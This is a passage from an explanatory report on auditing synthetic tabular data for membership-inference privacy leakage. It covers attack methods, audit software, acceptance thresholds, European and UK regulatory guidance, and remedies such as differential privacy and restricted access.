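Across datasets and generators, ReMIA's scores correlated at 0.64 with the attack on a typical record, but at only 0.17 with the attack on the most unusual one, which is not distinguishable from zero. The method therefore loses information about the people most at risk. It also tests the training procedure on less data than the real release would use, which probably overstates the leakage. It is better suited to quick comparisons between settings than to a final decision. ReMIA's developers work for Aindo and included the company's own synthetic data generator in the tests.

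Pathak and colleagues train no extra generators. Their method measures the distance d from each real record to the nearest synthetic one, then fits one smooth curve to the members' distances and another to the non-members'. If f_M and f_N are the heights of these curves, the probability of membership is

P(member | d) = f_M(d) / (f_M(d) + f_N(d)).

If the curves for members and non-members have heights of 0.6 and 0.2 at a record's distance, the probability that the record is a member is 75%, assuming that half of the candidates are members. If only 1% were, the probability would be about 3%.

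Calculating the distances took 30 to 90 minutes for datasets of several hundred thousand records. The remaining steps took between 27 seconds and 15 minutes on the machine that ran the shadow models. The paper's claim that the method is 200,000 times faster makes sense only as a per-record comparison, because the shadow-model attack covered ten records and this method covered tens of thousands.

The method misses anything the distance measure doesn't capture, such as a unique value in one column. When the probability always falls as distance grows, the method also ranks people exactly as the plain nearest-record attack does. It therefore mainly adds a probability rather than making the attack stronger.

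A second version is for an attacker who knows no members. It assumes that records closer than a chosen distance are members and fits the curves to those guesses. Pathak and colleagues report that it had a higher F1 score, which combines precision with the share of members found, than a simple distance threshold. On the intensive care data, however, the F1 scores only approached 0.67, which an attacker could get by labelling everyone a member.

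Some of the paper's other results also call for caution. The first version was right 84% of the time against CTGAN on Texas hospital data, although CTGAN had trained on about 460,000 rows and leaked little in most other studies. A systematic difference between members and non-members could explain this, and an auditor who got such a result should check for one. The paper also reports TPRs of at least 10% at an FPR of one in a million on census data, but the test had only about 85,000 non-members, too few to measure such a low rate.

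### Software

Four packages cover most of this work. One is TAPAS, a toolbox by Houssiau and colleagues that runs shadow-model attacks and suits tests of individual records. The user has to connect the generator so that TAPAS can retrain it.

*Synth-MIA*, by Ward and colleagues, needs no connection to the generator, so it suits the first round of attacks on a finished table. The user supplies the training, holdout, reference and synthetic tables, and the package converts them to numbers, runs its attacks and reports the AUC and the TPR at several FPRs. It learns the conversion only from the synthetic or reference data, because learning it from the training data would give the simulated attacker information that a real one lacks.

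The Vector Institute, which ran the MIDST challenge, publishes midst-toolkit for testing diffusion models that generate tables. The toolkit includes attacks based on successful challenge entries, so it is the natural choice for auditing a TabDDPM or ClavaDDPM model when the auditor has its weights.

Templ and Thees's *riskutility* describes an R package with more than 30 measures of risk. These include DOMIAS, as well as a classifier-based attack and a singling-out test, which checks how often a combination of values from the synthetic data matches exactly one real person. In the package's demonstration, 52 of 500 combinations matched exactly one person in the training data and 48 matched exactly one person in the holdout data, so the synthetic table added almost no singling-out risk.

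The package's automatic verdicts need checking. In the same demonstration, the synthetic rows were random draws unrelated to the real ones, yet the DCR check printed a privacy warning because 81% of them were closer to a training row than to a holdout row. A share of about 80% would be expected simply because there were 400 training rows and 100 holdout rows.

### Objections from data holders

The tests of mismatched shadow models suggest that keeping the generator's settings secret protects less than data holders hope, which weakens the objection that an audit assumes too strong an attacker. A data holder can run attacks with and without knowledge of the generator and base its decision on the access that outsiders will have. It can treat the stronger attack as a warning of what a leaked model or a better method might reveal.

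There is no agreed threshold for an acceptable result. Pathak and colleagues suggest that the TPR at low FPRs should be no more than 20 times the FPR. That limit would let an attacker identify up to a fifth of the members at an FPR of 1%. The invented network's first table would pass easily, despite the patient with an AUC of 0.88. Templ and Thees count an AUC below 0.55 as low risk for the classifier attack and below 0.6 for DOMIAS. Steier and colleagues, who work for the synthetic data company Gretel, describe a grading system that averages the results of many simulated attacks, which can hide a strong attack among weak ones.

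The acceptable limit on attack success depends on the dataset, because membership is more sensitive in some datasets than in others. The data holder has to choose a limit that fits the harm that revealing membership could cause, write it down before the audit, and report the measured rates so that others can apply a stricter limit.

Having to hold out data is a real drawback of an audit, but a smaller one than it seems. Ward and colleagues point out that few data holders would give up half of their records for a privacy test. Their benchmark used the 20% that researchers commonly hold out to test usefulness. Steier and colleagues describe audits with only 5% held out. For a table of 1,000 people, that leaves 50 non-members, too few to measure a low false positive rate.

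A dataset of 100 people with a rare disease has few records to set aside for a test. The data holder can instead train many generators on different random subsets, so that each person is sometimes a member and sometimes not, but this tests the procedure more than the final table. Leakage also tends to be greatest for small datasets, so a data holder that cannot spare any records for a test has good reason to restrict access to the synthetic table.

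### What data protection authorities ask for

European law sets no maximum attack score. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), data are anonymous if they do not relate to a person who is identified or could be identified by means that somebody is reasonably likely to use. Since 2014, European regulators have judged anonymisation by whether someone can single out a person, link records about the same person, or infer information about them.

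The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, is revising this test. On 7 July 2026 it adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which are meant to provide a practical framework for deciding whether anonymisation has succeeded. According to PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3-part framework for ad data* (2026), the draft replaces the three criteria and adds an element on re-identification by inference. The public consultation ends on 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), and the final text may differ from the draft.

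The draft also follows the EU Court of Justice's ruling in *EDPS v SRB*. The law firm Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that the same dataset can be personal data for one party and anonymous for another, depending on what each can realistically do with it. The attacker an auditor should simulate therefore depends on who will have access to the data. A hospital that shares a table with one research group under contract can consider what that group holds, but if it publishes the table, it also has to consider insurers, employers and relatives.

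The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, from December 2024, covers AI models trained on personal data, so it matters most to data holders who want to share the generator itself. Under the opinion, a model is anonymous only if the likelihood of obtaining people's data from it, by direct extraction or through queries, is insignificant. The opinion lists membership inference among the attacks developers should test against.

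The UK Information Commissioner's Office published guidance on anonymisation in March 2025. The office asks organisations to make the risk of identification sufficiently remote and suggests imagining a "motivated intruder", a competent and determined person without specialist skills. A shadow-model attack is well beyond this person's abilities. However, the office names membership inference as a risk of synthetic data in its separate guidance on privacy-enhancing technologies.

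A successful attack under realistic conditions is strong evidence against a claim that a table is anonymous, especially if membership reveals a diagnosis. It does not settle the legal question alone, because the attacker in the test already holds the target's record, and a court or regulator would ask who could realistically get that record. A failed attack can support a claim of anonymity if the audit documents the attacker's assumed access, the controls and the uncertainty intervals, but it cannot prove the claim, since a better attack may be reasonably available to somebody else.

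### After a bad result

The individual tests show whether the problem lies with a few people or with the generator as a whole. If one rare value exposes someone, merging it into a broader category removes that leak with a known loss of detail. That loss may be unacceptable if researchers want the table to study rare conditions.

If leakage is more general, training on data from more people usually helps most. Shorter training can also help, and in the tests of TabDiff on bank transactions it would have reduced quality only slightly.

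Publishing fewer rows is easy but less reliable. Ward and colleagues generated one, two and three times as many rows as the training set had, and the number of rows had only a small effect on the highest AUC. The earlier tests of ClavaDDPM suggest that cutting a very large release may help more. However, a smaller table does not protect anyone whose record has a near copy in it.

Differential privacy is the only one of these remedies that limits every possible attack. At ε = 2, no attack can identify more than 7.4% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, if each person contributes only one row. The method in *CoRTeC* uses the whole privacy budget on a file of noisy counts, such as the number of patients in each age band with each outcome. Anyone can then generate any number of rows from the file without weakening the guarantee.

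This does not always ruin the data. On Adult, classifiers trained on synthetic rows from the best version at ε = 2 came within 0.02 AUC of classifiers trained on the same number of real rows. On an American health survey, the average gap was up to 0.031. But on both datasets, the synthetic rows reproduced relations between pairs of columns less accurately than rows from AIM, a differentially private generator. A data holder therefore has to check the relations its users need.

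The data holder can also restrict access, for example by letting approved researchers use the table in a secure system under a contract that forbids attacks. The leak remains, but far fewer people can exploit it. Some users do not need realistic data. Researchers who use the Simulacrum to prepare their analysis code mainly need the right columns and plausible values. A crude generator that ignores most relations between columns can provide those with much less risk.
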